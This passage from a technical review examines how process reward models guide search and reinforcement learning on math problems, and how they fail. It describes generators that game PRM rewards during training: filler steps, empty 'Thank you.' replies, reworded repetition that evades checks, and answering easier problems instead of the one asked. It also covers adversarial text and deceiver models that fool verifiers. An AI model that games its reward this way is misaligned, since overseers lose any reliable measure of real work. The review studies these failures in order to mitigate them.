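The main guarantee assumes that the algorithm has an exact check for complete solutions and that every partial solution's score is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. The distribution of finished solutions can then be made as close as desired to the ideal one. If the check only marks solutions right or wrong, the ideal distribution is the one you would get by sampling from the generator and keeping only correct solutions. The required number of moves grows with the square of the solution's length and the fourth power of 1 + ε. A run may end on an unfinished solution, so the algorithm may need several attempts, and their number grows roughly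 in proportion to the length.

Neither assumption fits PRM-guided search on mathematics problems very well. The search has no exact check of the final answer, so it would still go wrong if some feature made the verifier overrate complete solutions. The errors can also be large. In one of Snell and colleagues' examples, correct steps scored about 0.02. If their true chance of success was 0.5, the score was off by a factor of 25, and 25⁴ is about 390,000.

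A second theorem doesn't require the exact check and limits only the average error, but its guarantee is much weaker. It limits how much rarer most solutions typical of the ideal distribution can be in the output. For a ten-step solution with average errors of 10%, if one typical solution in ten may fall outside the guarantee, the rest can still be up to about 5,800 times rarer than in the ideal distribution. The theorem also limits error in the ratio of scores to true values, whereas ordinary training aims at small absolute differences. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that a limit on the absolute difference would not be enough unless it were extremely small.

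The VGB experiments test distributions of text rather than mathematical reasoning. In one, Qwen2.5-0.5B generated test cases for a Python function, with an exact check at the end. VGB matched the ideal spread of test lengths better than the same sampler without backtracking, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. It was no better at matching the types of object in the tests, and about equal in variety. On strings of balanced brackets, with a trained verifier and about the same number of generator calls, none of the baseline settings beat VGB on both accuracy and variety. On writing a sentence without the letter "e", GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent.

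These benefits mostly required extra computation. The experiments stopped each run at the first complete solution instead of after a fixed number of moves, so the theorems do not strictly apply.

### Particle methods

Particle methods keep a fixed number of partial solutions, called particles. In each round, the generator extends every particle by one step, and the method then draws a new set from them at random, with replacement. A particle's chance of being drawn depends on its new score divided by its previous one, because the previous score already affected the last draw.

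In the first round there is no previous score, so the method resamples particles in proportion to their current scores. If four particles score 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the new set contains on average 1.8 copies of the first and 0.6 of the third. The third has a 48% chance of surviving, whereas a beam search that keeps two prefixes would certainly drop it. But particle methods usually can't return to a prefix that wasn't drawn.

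Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2024, adds a trained model that predicts how well each partial solution will turn out. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a 2025 paper on particle methods by Puri and colleagues as evidence that sampling handles imperfect verifiers better than maximizing does. They also point out that particle methods lack guarantees for limited computation, and leave open whether these methods could match VGB's guarantees.

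Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, tested the twisted method with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct as the generator. With 25 particles, it scored 78.7% on MATH and averaged 57.5% over five benchmarks. A score-weighted vote over 25 independent solutions, with no resampling of partial solutions, used about as many tokens and did better, scoring 80.5% on MATH and averaging 59.4%.

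### Combining step scores with a vote

Fadeeva and colleagues propose a method that uses scores during generation but keeps the solutions independent. It uses two verifiers. One is the PRM that Cinquin and colleagues used, which estimates V, the chance that the latest step is correct. The other is a copy of that PRM trained further to predict Q, the share of ten rollouts from a prefix that reach the right answer. Q is meant to offset the credit that V gives to steps that only restate the problem.

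To generate each step, the method samples a candidate and accepts it with probability (V × Q)^α. If it rejects five candidates in a row, it draws one of the five at random, weighted strongly toward high scores. It generates five independent solutions this way and takes a majority vote on their answers.

The exponent α controls how much the scores matter. A candidate with V × Q = 0.95 passes 95% of the time at α = 1 and 60% at α = 10. For a candidate at 0.8, the chances are 80% and 11%.

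The benchmarks were MATH, OlympiadBench, and sets of science, common-sense and logic questions. The PRM was trained on mathematics, so the science, common-sense and logic questions were far from its training data. The token counts below are per MATH problem.

| Method | MATH | Mean of five benchmarks | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 70.6% | 47.9% | 587 |
| Weighted vote of 25 | 80.5% | 59.4% | 14,791 |
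| Beam search by V, top score wins | 77.4% | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search by V, majority vote | 78.4% | 57.0% | 19,911 |
| Beam search by Q, top score wins | 80.1% | 58.7% | 12,337 |
| Beam search by Q, majority vote | 79.0% | 60.7% | 12,639 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, α = 1 | 80.1% | 59.5% | 10,138 |
| Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency, α = 10 | 81.1% | 63.1% | 15,179 |

On MATH, the new method barely beats the weighted vote. Its advantage comes from the other benchmarks. On all three non-mathematical ones, beam search guided by V did worse than a single sample. On the science questions, it got 44.8% right, compared with 56.0% for a single sample.

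Much of the loss came from choosing the final answer by top score. With a majority vote instead, the same search guided by V averaged 11 points more, so many of its finished solutions were right but scored below a wrong one. Adding V to a beam search guided by Q also seems to have hurt. Fadeeva and colleagues report that beam search reached 46.0% with V alone, 53.6% with the two scores combined and 58.7% with Q alone. In their own method, the combination helped slightly, averaging 63.1% at α = 10, compared with 62.4% for Q alone and 61.8% for V alone.

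In smaller tests on 100 problems per benchmark, beam search got worse on OlympiadBench and the science questions as its budget grew, but remained competitive on MATH. The new method was more stable and also held up better on the science questions when the researchers added random noise to the scores.

The results for different values of α suggest that random selection helps less than the method's design implies. At α = 1, where the method picks candidates in proportion to their scores, it averaged 59.5%, about the same as the weighted vote. It did best at α = 10, where it mostly picks the higher-scoring candidate unless several score close to 1, and fell to 62.5% at α = 20. Much of its advantage over beam search may therefore come from writing five independent solutions, so that one overrated step can't spread to all of them. Running five separate greedy searches with the same combined score,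 then taking a vote, would show whether the randomness adds anything.

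## Padding, repetition and very short solutions

Random selection, voting and backtracking change how a search uses the step scores, but not which text the PRM overrates. A PRM trained to detect mistakes may overrate text with no mathematics in it, because a line such as "And we're done!" can't contain an arithmetic mistake. Whether adding such a line raises the solution's score depends on the aggregation rule.

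### What each aggregation rule rewards

Suppose a three-step solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8, and the generator adds two filler steps that score 0.98 each. The last column shows a rival solution with a single step.

| Rule | Original | With two filler steps | One step at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.30 | 4.26 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Last step | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
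| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Product | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.85 |

A filler step raises the sum of the step scores if it scores above zero, the mean if it scores above the current mean, and the last-step score if it scores above the current last step. It can't raise the minimum or the product, but those two rules favour short solutions, because every further step is another chance of a low score. Under both, a one-step solution that just states an answer can beat a longer one.

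*Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (2025) adds up step rewards during beam search and normalizes the total by length, a common correction for the bias toward longer chains. A chain then doesn't score higher just because it has more steps, but filler steps that score above the chain's average still raise its score.

The minimum and the product also give less protection during a search than the table suggests. In beam search, all unfinished prefixes in a round have the same number of steps, so filler competes with real steps. Suppose the first two steps of a prefix scored 0.9 and 0.6, and the candidates for the third are a calculation that scores 0.8 and a filler line that scores 0.98. The minimum is 0.6 with either candidate, so it ties them, and every other rule ranks the filler first. If the calculation scored 0.5, the minimum would rank the filler first too.

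A verifier that gave each prefix its exact chance of success would largely avoid this. Filler leaves that chance unchanged, while the chances after the generator's possible next steps average to the same value, so the best of several real steps will usually score higher than filler. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) defines its step score as the probability of reaching the correct answer from the current prefix. In beam search with two Qwen2.5-Math generators, its reward model gave the highest accuracy of those compared on both MATH and Gaokao2023, but this doesn't show that less padding was the reason.

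Most PRMs are trained on imbalanced labels. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that in PRM800K, positive labels are much more common for steps than for whole solutions, because a wrong solution can contain many correct steps. PRMs trained on such labels tend to classify too many steps as correct. This tendency may inflate the scores of filler steps, since they contain nothing that resembles an error.

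*PRMBench* (2025) tests whether PRMs detect steps that are unnecessary or that circle back to an earlier one. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) lists results for five open PRMs of 7 or 8 billion parameters, which scored between 47 and 60 out of 100 on these tests. Four of the five scored lower on them than on tests of whether the reasoning is sound. One PRM trained on PRM800K scored 52 on the redundancy tests and 71 on the soundness tests.

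### Solution length under different PRMs

The choice of PRM can change how much text a search generates. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Runze Liu and colleagues ran best-of-N, beam search and Diverse Verifier Tree Search with seven PRMs of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used generators from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families on problems from MATH and the 2024 AIME.

Two of the PRMs came from the RLHFlow project and started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but one was trained on solutions written by a Mistral model and the other on those by a DeepSeek model. With the same generator and budget, searches guided by the DeepSeek-trained PRM consistently used more tokens, nearly twice as many.

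| Training data | Mistral-trained PRM | DeepSeek-trained PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per solution | 236.9 | 333.1 |
| Tokens per step | 46.6 | 58.4 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that each PRM became biased toward the lengths in its training data. This is plausible, although the training solutions differed in length by only 41% and the search output by almost 100%. Selecting at every step could amplify a small preference. The two datasets also differ in more than length, and a PRM that is better at rejecting hasty solutions would lead the search to longer output even without a length bias. Scoring the same solutions with both PRMs would help distinguish these explanations.

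One of their cases shows the difference on a problem that asks for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as the generator, the search guided by the Mistral-trained PRM used 890 tokens and answered 660, which contains two sixes. The PRM scored the false claim that 220 is a multiple of 30 at 0.56 and the final answer at 0.81. The search guided by the DeepSeek-trained PRM used 2,419 tokens and tried 200, 220, 2200, 2020 and 22000 before reaching the right answer, 2220. The extra length came from slow but genuine work, so a long solution isn't necessarily padded.

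Across the experiments, longer output did not reliably bring better answers. With Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, searches guided by either RLHFlow PRM did poorly, sometimes worse than a majority vote. Searches guided by the Skywork and Qwen PRMs improved as the budget grew. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM led to longer output than the Skywork PRM of the same size, but nearly the same accuracy.

The length of a single step can also matter. Two solutions to a problem about bags of coins both correctly answer 203. One ends with a 31-token step that only states the answer, which scores 0.68. The other combines the last of the algebra with the answer in one 283-token step, which scores 0.12. Liu and colleagues present this as a bias against long steps. But the long step also contains more work to check, so a fairer test would split the same text with extra line breaks and score it again.

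Other PRMs may have the opposite bias and overrate long steps. *CoLD* (2025) corrects for this by estimating how much of a step's score comes from length alone and subtracting that amount, along with a penalty proportional to length. The same correction would make the error in the coin example worse.

The remaining errors have little to do with length, and they show why no aggregation rule is safe. The scores for a correct simplification of √242 to 11√2 fall from 0.90 at the first line to 0.46 at the answer, so both the minimum and the last-step rule underrate it. A wrong solution to a geometry problem scores 0.20 at its first step and 0.92 at its last, so the minimum rejects it but the last-step rule accepts it. A third solution uses the wrong side of a triangle to compute a sine, but every step scores at least 0.90, so both rules accept it.

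The minimum step score resists padding, but it can be a poor way to choose an answer. When Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork PRM to choose the top-scoring solution to each MATH problem, accuracy was 83.0% by minimum, 84.4% by last step and 85.8% by mean. A plain majority vote got 86.8%. With the Qwen PRM of the same size, the three accuracies were within 0.4 percentage points of one another. If padding had been the main source of error, the last step and the mean should have done worse than the minimum.

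### Padding under reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning uses the same scores as rewards to train the generator. The generator writes solutions, and training makes high-reward text more likely. Over hundreds of updates, this can raise the scores much more than a search can.

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and tested it on MATH. They trained their PRM on hard rollout labels, with eight rollouts per step. The reward for a solution was the sum of its step scores plus a bonus for a correct final answer.

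Before training, the generator solved 24.9% of the problems. Training on the correctness bonus alone raised this to 30.6%. With the PRM's scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after one pass through the training data, and the solutions grew much longer. Adding an ORM's score for the complete solution instead gave 30.6%, the same as the correctness bonus alone.

When asked for the tenth term of a number sequence, the trained generator wrote the steps "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". Each scored between 0.93 and 0.98, though the generator never established a formula. Later steps were just an emoji or a single word such as "ready" or "nothing", and scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The total reward was 146.42, which would take well over a hundred steps to reach.

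The high scores for the opening steps make sense because these steps, like a restated question, don't change a capable completer's chance of success. The PRM gave the later nonsense low scores, but when step scores are summed, even a step scored 0.12 raises the total. A correct answer was worth 5 points in the training runs, so 42 steps at 0.12 would add more reward than solving the problem.

To confirm this, Gao and colleagues edited finished solutions by hand. They added nonsense steps such as "Step done", repeated a middle step or repeated the final sentence, and compared the summed reward with that of the original. Adding nonsense steps or repeating a middle step raised the reward greatly. Because the reasoning did not change, this is good evidence of an exploit.

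Two standard remedies did not fully work. Dividing the total reward by the number of steps still favoured a solution that repeated its last sentence often enough, as the mean does in the table above. Subtracting a fixed penalty per step failed on all three kinds of padding. If the penalty is 0.5, a filler step that scores 0.98 still adds 0.48 to the total. A penalty large enough to prevent this would also heavily penalise every real step.

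Gao and colleagues propose two other changes to the reward. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and cuts off anything above zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}}=\min(r_k-\eta,\,0).$$

With η = 0.9, the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 become 0, −0.3 and −0.1, for a total of −0.4. The two filler steps add nothing. But the total PRM reward can't exceed zero, and an empty reply with one high score already gets zero, so the correctness bonus has to provide the incentive to solve the problem.

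Delta gives each step its own score minus the next step's score, except that the next-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets 0. For the three-step solution, the rewards are 0.3, 0.6 and 0, which add up to 0.9. With the two filler steps, they are 0.3, −0.2, −0.18, 0.98 and 0, which also add up to 0.9. The intermediate scores cancel, so the total equals the first step's score, however long the solution is.

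Delta stops extra steps from raising the total reward, but filler can still have an advantage. Gao and colleagues prove that, for every step except the last, the total reward from that step onward equals the step's score plus the correctness bonus. A filler line scored 0.98 therefore still gets more credit than a calculation scored 0.8 in the same place, unless the filler makes a correct answer less likely.

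Clip alone reached 30.3%, Delta 30.7% and the two together 31.4%. The changes prevented the collapse, but the PRM then added little to what the correctness bonus had already achieved. Across six generators of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the combined method beat the bonus alone on MATH by an average of about 0.4 points when the generator always wrote its most likely next token.

### From the sum to the minimum

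Cheng and colleagues blame the summing of step rewards. They trained a 7-billion-parameter PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 generators on about 8,000 MATH problems. With summed rewards, training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed at update 25. By update 80, its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% before training to around 30%.

The PRM gave planning steps higher scores than the calculations that followed, which sometimes contained errors. Training therefore made planning more likely and calculation less likely. In one example, the generator answers a trigonometry problem with seven titled steps but never calculates anything. The last step says to combine the results into a final value.

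Their replacement credits a solution with its lowest step score. In practice, they use a smooth approximation that weights low scores heavily:

$$r_i^{*}=\frac{e^{-r_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{-r_j/T}}\,r_i .$$

As T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the lowest-scoring step. At T = 0.1, the value they used, the solution with scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8 totals 0.64, and the two filler steps raise that only to 0.65. Under the plain sum, the same two steps add 1.96.

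Training with this reward and without correct answers stayed stable for more than 200 updates, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when trained on correct answers alone. But at update 270, the PRM's rewards rose sharply while the share of correct answers fell. The 49.3% comes from the best saved version of the model, and choosing that version required knowing which answers were right.

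In the late failure, the opposite of padding, the generator learned to reply with only "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The PRM reads from left to right, so a step's score cannot depend on whether anything follows it. "Thank you." contains no mistake and might be a harmless opening. When it is the whole reply, there is also no later step to lower the minimum step score. Cheng and colleagues saw this failure in every run that relied on the PRM alone and consider it inevitable with current PRMs of this kind.

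A second cause of very short output was the way one version of training compared each solution with others to the same problem. It subtracted the others' average step reward once for every step, so solutions with more steps lost more reward. The generator learned to leave out the blank lines that separate steps, which made an entire solution count as one step. In the published example, that single step contains a wrong calculation of a triangle's median. Subtracting the average per token instead removed the incentive to do this.

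To prevent the empty replies, Cheng and colleagues added a correctness reward for a tenth of the problems. Training became about as stable as when every problem had a correctness reward, and average accuracy rose above that of the PRM alone, to 53.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy went from 60.0% to 82.5%, a difference of only nine problems out of 40. On the other two generators, the mixed reward beat the next-best option by 2.0 and 2.7 points, which makes a real benefit more likely.

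A repetitive solution can still reach the correct answer. At update 361 of a run with the PRM's rewards doubled, Qwen2.5-7B began producing long, highly repetitive solutions that ended in correct answers. By update 365, training had collapsed. Treating such solutions as wrong helped little, because the generator learned to reword its repetitions with near-synonyms that the repetition check missed.

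The same problem can affect a model that judges answers. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes training a generative reward model with a process reward for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. It had earlier written too many critiques because it was rewarded for how many of the human points it covered.

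### What only training has produced

Snell and colleagues reported that search produced repeated closing lines and solutions of only one or two steps. The length of search output also varies with the PRM. The emoji, the plans without calculations, the solutions deliberately not divided into steps and the "Thank you" replies appeared in training rather than in search. Few search experiments count such features, so their absence from the search results is not strong evidence that they never occur there.

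There is good reason to expect very short solutions mainly in training, because a search can only choose from what an unchanged generator proposes. Best-of-N makes any particular solution at most N times as likely as ordinary sampling does. Greedy search can raise the likelihood of a particular step by the same factor every time it chooses one, which is enough for common filler to accumulate. If the generator writes a closing remark one time in ten, at least one of eight candidates will include one 57% of the time. But if it replies "Thank you." to one problem in a million, that reply will appear among 256 candidates only about once in 4,000 searches.

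Training has no such limit, because each update starts from the generator produced by the previous one. If each rewarded update doubled the probability of a one-in-a-million reply, twenty updates would make it almost certain. Cheng and colleagues sampled 512 solutions per update, which gave a rare reply many chances to appear. They and Gao and colleagues both penalized the generator for moving away from its original behaviour, but it still produced these outputs.

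Training and search also tend to combine PRM scores differently. The string of nonsense steps earned a high reward in training because the reward was the sum of the step scores. A search that ranked solutions by their minimum or last step score would have scored it below 0.2. A reply without an answer also can't win a vote over final answers. However, "Thank you." could still be selected in best-of-N by minimum score if the generator ever produced it.

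## Flawed reasoning that scores well

A PRM may overrate filler because filler contains nothing to check, but its main purpose is to catch errors like wrong calculations and unfounded assumptions. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how often flawed reasoning gets a high score. They concluded that current PRMs detect fluent writing and do not verify reasoning.

The three tests used three open PRMs: two from Skywork, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The Skywork PRMs estimate the chance of success, so each solution received the score of its last step. The Qwen PRM was trained to find the first error, so each solution received its lowest step score. None of the tests involved a search.

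### Edited solutions

For the first test, GPT-4o edited solutions from ProcessBench in eight ways, and the two 7-billion-parameter PRMs scored the solutions before and after each edit. Four of the edits change only the wording, so they should not affect the score. The other four break the reasoning or its link to the question. The table shows the average change in score.

| Edit | Skywork PRM | Qwen PRM |
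|---|---|---|
| Reworded | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Made wordier | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Made more concise | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Reordered within a step | −0.02 | −0.03 |
| Question removed | −0.20 | −0.07 |
| Paired with an unrelated question | −0.20 | −0.32 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.45 | −0.85 |
| Unfounded assumption added | −0.15 | −0.78 |

Rewording a solution or making it wordier nearly always changed its score by less than 0.1. Wordier solutions scored slightly lower on average, which is evidence against a simple length bias in these two PRMs.

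A change that small can still matter in a search, because competing candidates often score within a few hundredths of each other. When reasoning was reworded, the change in the Skywork PRM's score had a standard deviation of 0.05. If each wording has an independent error, the standard deviation of that error is about 0.035, and the highest-scoring of eight wordings of the same reasoning would score about 0.05 above average. In the first round of the fraction problem, an extra 0.05 would have lifted C, at 0.86, above B, at 0.88.

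Tiwari and colleagues report contradictory results for solutions paired with unrelated questions, such as a solution about Jeff's walk to work placed under a question about the length of a rope. They write that the Skywork PRM reliably penalises such pairs, with a peak in the distribution at a fall of about 0.8, while the Qwen PRM's scores hardly change. But their averages show a larger fall for the Qwen PRM. The Skywork PRM's average change is −0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.25, so at most about 15% of its scores can have fallen by 0.8 or more. It seems safest to conclude that both PRMs often leave the score of an irrelevant solution largely unchanged.

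Solutions with invented assumptions also kept high scores too often. The Qwen PRM's score changes clustered near −1 and near 0. If every change had been exactly −1 or 0, the average of −0.78 would mean that 22% of the corrupted solutions kept their original score. The Skywork PRM's smaller score changes are easier to justify. In the published example, the edit inserts an assumption that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues "with the calculation accordingly". If the calculation doesn't change, the final answer may still be right, so a PRM that predicts success would not need to lower the score much.

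During search, the generator's prompt includes the question, so it will rarely answer an unrelated one. It is more likely to miscopy a number, which resembles the edit that both PRMs penalised most. An unsupported assumption is more dangerous, especially under the Skywork PRM, because one plausible sentence can introduce it into a solution.

### Optimizing the text and the generator

When Tiwari and colleagues optimized text added to flawed solutions to raise their scores, the scores rose from 0.24 to 0.95 under the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, but only from 0.29 to 0.35 under the 7-billion-parameter one, and not at all under the Qwen PRM. This shows how wrong a score can be, but not how often a generator would write such text during a search. The smallest PRM's weakness still matters because small verifiers take little compute to run on every candidate. Joo and Klabjan, for example,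 guided their searches with a Skywork PRM of that size.

The third test trained a generator, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on problems from the 2024 AIME, with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the small Skywork PRM, the average reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%, or about one problem in 30. With the Qwen PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The paper's headline result, a reward above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, therefore fits the second run better than the first.

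The two PRMs produced opposite styles. Under the Qwen PRM, the generator answered every problem with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This line contains no mistake, like "Thank you." in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the same outcome with a larger generator, Qwen2.5-7B, which began to return empty or extremely short replies after about 30 rounds of training on a supervised PRM.

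Under the Skywork PRM, the generator wrote elaborate solutions that resembled careful mathematics but were wrong. The difference probably comes from what the two PRMs predict. An opening line does little to make success more likely, so a PRM that forecasts success should give it a low score on a hard problem. To score well, the generator has to write something that looks close to an answer.

Tiwari and colleagues measured how much of the Skywork reward came from style by rewording the trained generator's solutions to 2025 AIME problems and scoring them again. The untrained generator's solutions averaged 0.246, the trained generator's 0.641 and the reworded versions 0.472. Rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gained in training, or 43%.

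Rewording ordinary solutions lowered their scores by only about 0.02, but that figure comes from the larger Skywork PRM. If rewording them affects the smaller PRM's scores about as little, then training must have exploited the smaller PRM by finding phrasing that it scores too highly and that ordinary solutions seldom contain. Rewording the untrained generator's solutions and scoring them with the smaller PRM would test that assumption.

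Tiwari and colleagues call the remaining 57% of the gain the "content component", a term that is accurate only if it covers wrong content too. This share does not measure better reasoning, because rewording can leave needless complexity and wrong arguments in place, and the PRM may overrate those as well.

The low accuracy is weak evidence by itself. A 1.5-billion-parameter generator could solve few AIME problems anyway, so it had almost no accuracy to lose and almost no correct solutions for training to reinforce. The rise in reward for wrong solutions does show the PRMs' errors. Generators that started with higher accuracy have also got worse, including the one that Gao and colleagues trained on summed step scores. *PAPO* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, trained only on process scores from a language-model judge, fell to 2.4% on OlympiadBench. When it could not solve a hard problem, it wrote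 a short, tidy solution to a simple one instead.

For search, elaborate wrong solutions are more worrying than near-empty replies because they end in an answer that could win a vote. The generator would have to write such solutions without being trained to, and it is most likely to do so on problems it can rarely solve. On those problems, a search may spend many rounds choosing among flawed candidates by how promising they look. This lowers accuracy only when a flawed candidate displaces one of the few sound ones, so the harm depends on how often the generator produces sound candidates.

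### Fluency or consistency

The plain-language summary of *Reward Under Attack* describes PRMs as rewarding answers that "merely sound like careful reasoning". The drop after rewording supports this for the small Skywork PRM, but the edited solutions are harder to reconcile with it. When GPT-4o changed the numbers in the question, the solution's score under the Qwen PRM fell by 0.85 on average, even though its wording, and therefore its fluency, had not changed. Most of the invented assumptions also lowered the score a lot under that PRM, although they were fluent too. The sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." beats a full solution because it makes no claim that could be wrong, not because it is better written.

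Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* that reward models mostly check whether a solution is coherent, a description that fits these results better. They found that removing the question hardly changed the models' scores, while altering numbers or disrupting the flow of the reasoning changed them significantly. The Qwen PRM's scores follow this pattern, falling by 0.07 when the question was missing, 0.32 when it was unrelated and 0.85 when its numbers contradicted the solution.

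A verifier of this kind would accept a coherent answer to the wrong question, as when the generator in *PAPO* solved simple problems instead of the hard ones. Verifiers that write a critique first can also reward flawed work. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a generator that failed at its problem, appended one that was already solved, and received full reward.

Xu and colleagues suggest that reward models may be better at ranking solutions than verifying them. That is mildly reassuring for search, which only needs a ranking. Candidates that continue the same prefix differ only in the new step, so the PRM mainly has to judge whether that step fits.

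But rewarding consistency could hurt a search that has already kept a wrong step. In the fraction problem, a continuation that calculates correctly with the reversed denominator is consistent with everything before it except the question, while one that corrects the denominator contradicts the previous line. A PRM that rewards consistency might therefore rank the correction lower, which would make an early mistake harder to recover from. Researchers could test this directly by inserting corrections into flawed prefixes and comparing their scores with those of continuations that keep the mistake.

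Tiwari and colleagues make a similar claim, that PRMs detect local features but miss global ones, such as progress toward a solution. The evidence supports their claim better than it supports the one about fluency.

### Reordered steps and confident wording

*EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) changed the structure of solutions without changing their meaning. It added steps that restate the progress so far, swapped steps that do not depend on each other, or began steps with phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". Llama 3 70B wrote the 4,687 solutions to problems from MATH, GSM8K and PRMBench. The researchers also had it insert a mistake into about half of them to get enough wrong solutions.

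They measured how well each PRM's scores correlated with correctness before and after each change, and how many solutions gained more than 10% of their original score. For every PRM, a solution's score was the mean of its step scores.

| PRM | Original correlation | Drop after restating | Drop after reordering | Scores raised by restating | Scores raised by reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 0.381 | 0.128 | 0.152 | 22.4% | 32.8% |
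| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM | 0.434 | 0.089 | 0.035 | 47.6% | 21.5% |
| Skywork | 0.412 | 0.048 | 0.115 | 11.8% | 30.2% |
| DeepSeek-Math | 0.395 | 0.093 | 0.049 | 38.8% | 15.1% |
| RLHFlow | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 1.9% | 1.4% |

Reordering lowered the correlation between scores and correctness most for Math-Shepherd and Skywork, while restating lowered it most for Qwen and DeepSeek. RLHFlow looks robust only because its correlation was low to begin with. Confident phrases lowered the correlation by only 0.020 at most for any PRM, which is further evidence that confident wording alone does not make a solution score well.

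The average shifts in score were tiny. For Math-Shepherd, they were −0.027 after restating, +0.021 after reordering and −0.003 after adding confident phrases. Individual scores can still change a lot, because gains and losses cancel out in the average. For example, adding a restatement that scores 0.8 for every step raises a solution's mean from 0.6 to 0.7, but lowers another's from 0.9 to 0.85. Counting relative gains also makes the effect look bigger, because a rise from 0.10 to 0.12 counts, though a solution that starts above 0.91 cannot gain 10%.

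Shihab and colleagues attribute the damage from reordering to noise unrelated to correctness. But they also report that, under Math-Shepherd, the scores of wrong solutions drifted upward while those of right ones changed little. A search would exploit this bias in favour of wrong solutions more consistently than it would exploit noise.

Some of the lower scores may be justified, however. Annotators judged 11.3% of a sample of reordered solutions invalid, usually because a step had lost something it depended on. At that rate, about 565 of the original 5,000 solutions would be invalid after reordering, but the researchers removed only 313 for all reasons combined. A PRM should give the remaining invalid solutions lower scores.

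In a search, these changes appear as differences between candidates. Two prefixes may do the same independent calculations in a different order, and a PRM that is sensitive to order will score one of them higher for no good reason, sometimes the flawed one. The figures for restating depend on the mean step score, so they do not apply to a search that ranks prefixes by the minimum or last step score. They are also specific to particular PRMs. *EST-PRM* lists an 8-billion-parameter Skywork model, which is not one of the two that Tiwari and colleagues tested.

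Adding fake verification steps can raise the score of a solution with a wrong answer. Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, took correct GSM8K solutions, gave them wrong answers and ran an automated search for added text that would raise their scores. The successful edits mostly added steps presented as checks of the wrong answer. Under the mean rule, the Qwen PRM scored at least one edited version above the correct original on 18 of 107 problems. The largest gain was 0.294, but gains exceeded 0.1 on only four problems. Under the minimum rule, where padding alone cannot raise the score, only one edit succeeded.

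The wrong answers got through because high-scoring steps diluted the low score of the mistake, not because the PRM rewarded the false checks. In a control experiment with the same budget, padding without false checks produced 47 successful edits, compared with 44 in the main experiment.

### Training a PRM against a deceiver

One way to correct PRMs that overrate certain mistakes is to find those mistakes and train on them. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) does this by training two copies of Llama 3.1 8B against each other. One copy, the deceiver, rewrites a correct step from a reference solution to make it wrong. The other is the PRM, which classifies steps as correct or incorrect.

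A program decides whether the rewritten step is wrong by comparing its numbers, symbols and operations with those of the reference step. The deceiver earns 1 point for a wrong step that the PRM accepts, earns nothing for a wrong step that the PRM catches, and loses 1 point if the step is still correct. The PRM earns 1 point for a correct judgement and loses 1 for an incorrect one. The two models take turns training, with five updates each. Half of the PRM's training steps come from reference solutions and half from current and earlier versions of the deceiver, so that the PRM can still detect the kinds of errors it saw earlier in training.

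The deceiver's mistakes became subtler as training went on. On a problem about a die whose faces change after the first roll, it miscounted the odd faces early in training. Later in training, it took a plain average of two probabilities when it should have taken a weighted one.

Juneja and colleagues report that the resulting PRM improved accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the strongest rival PRM, averaged over four generators of 12 to 120 billion parameters and five mathematics benchmarks, but the individual results in their table average only about 2.3 points. The gain is largest on OlympiadBench, at about 5 points. On MATH, the source of the training problems, accuracy was about 0.9 points lower on average with the new PRM than with its rival. The benefit therefore seems to come from unfamiliar problems, where a reliable scorer matters most for search.

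These results come from step-by-step guidance, but with at most five samples per step. Over-optimization usually appears at larger budgets, and Juneja and colleagues did not test whether the advantage lasts as the number of candidates grows.

They also used the PRM to train Gemma-3-12B. Accuracy on MATH rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 80.0% when training rewarded only final answers and 83.0% with the rival PRM. The runs with a PRM also rewarded correct final answers, so near-empty replies and elaborate wrong solutions would have lost that part of the reward. This makes the runs a milder test than the PRM-only training by Tiwari and colleagues.

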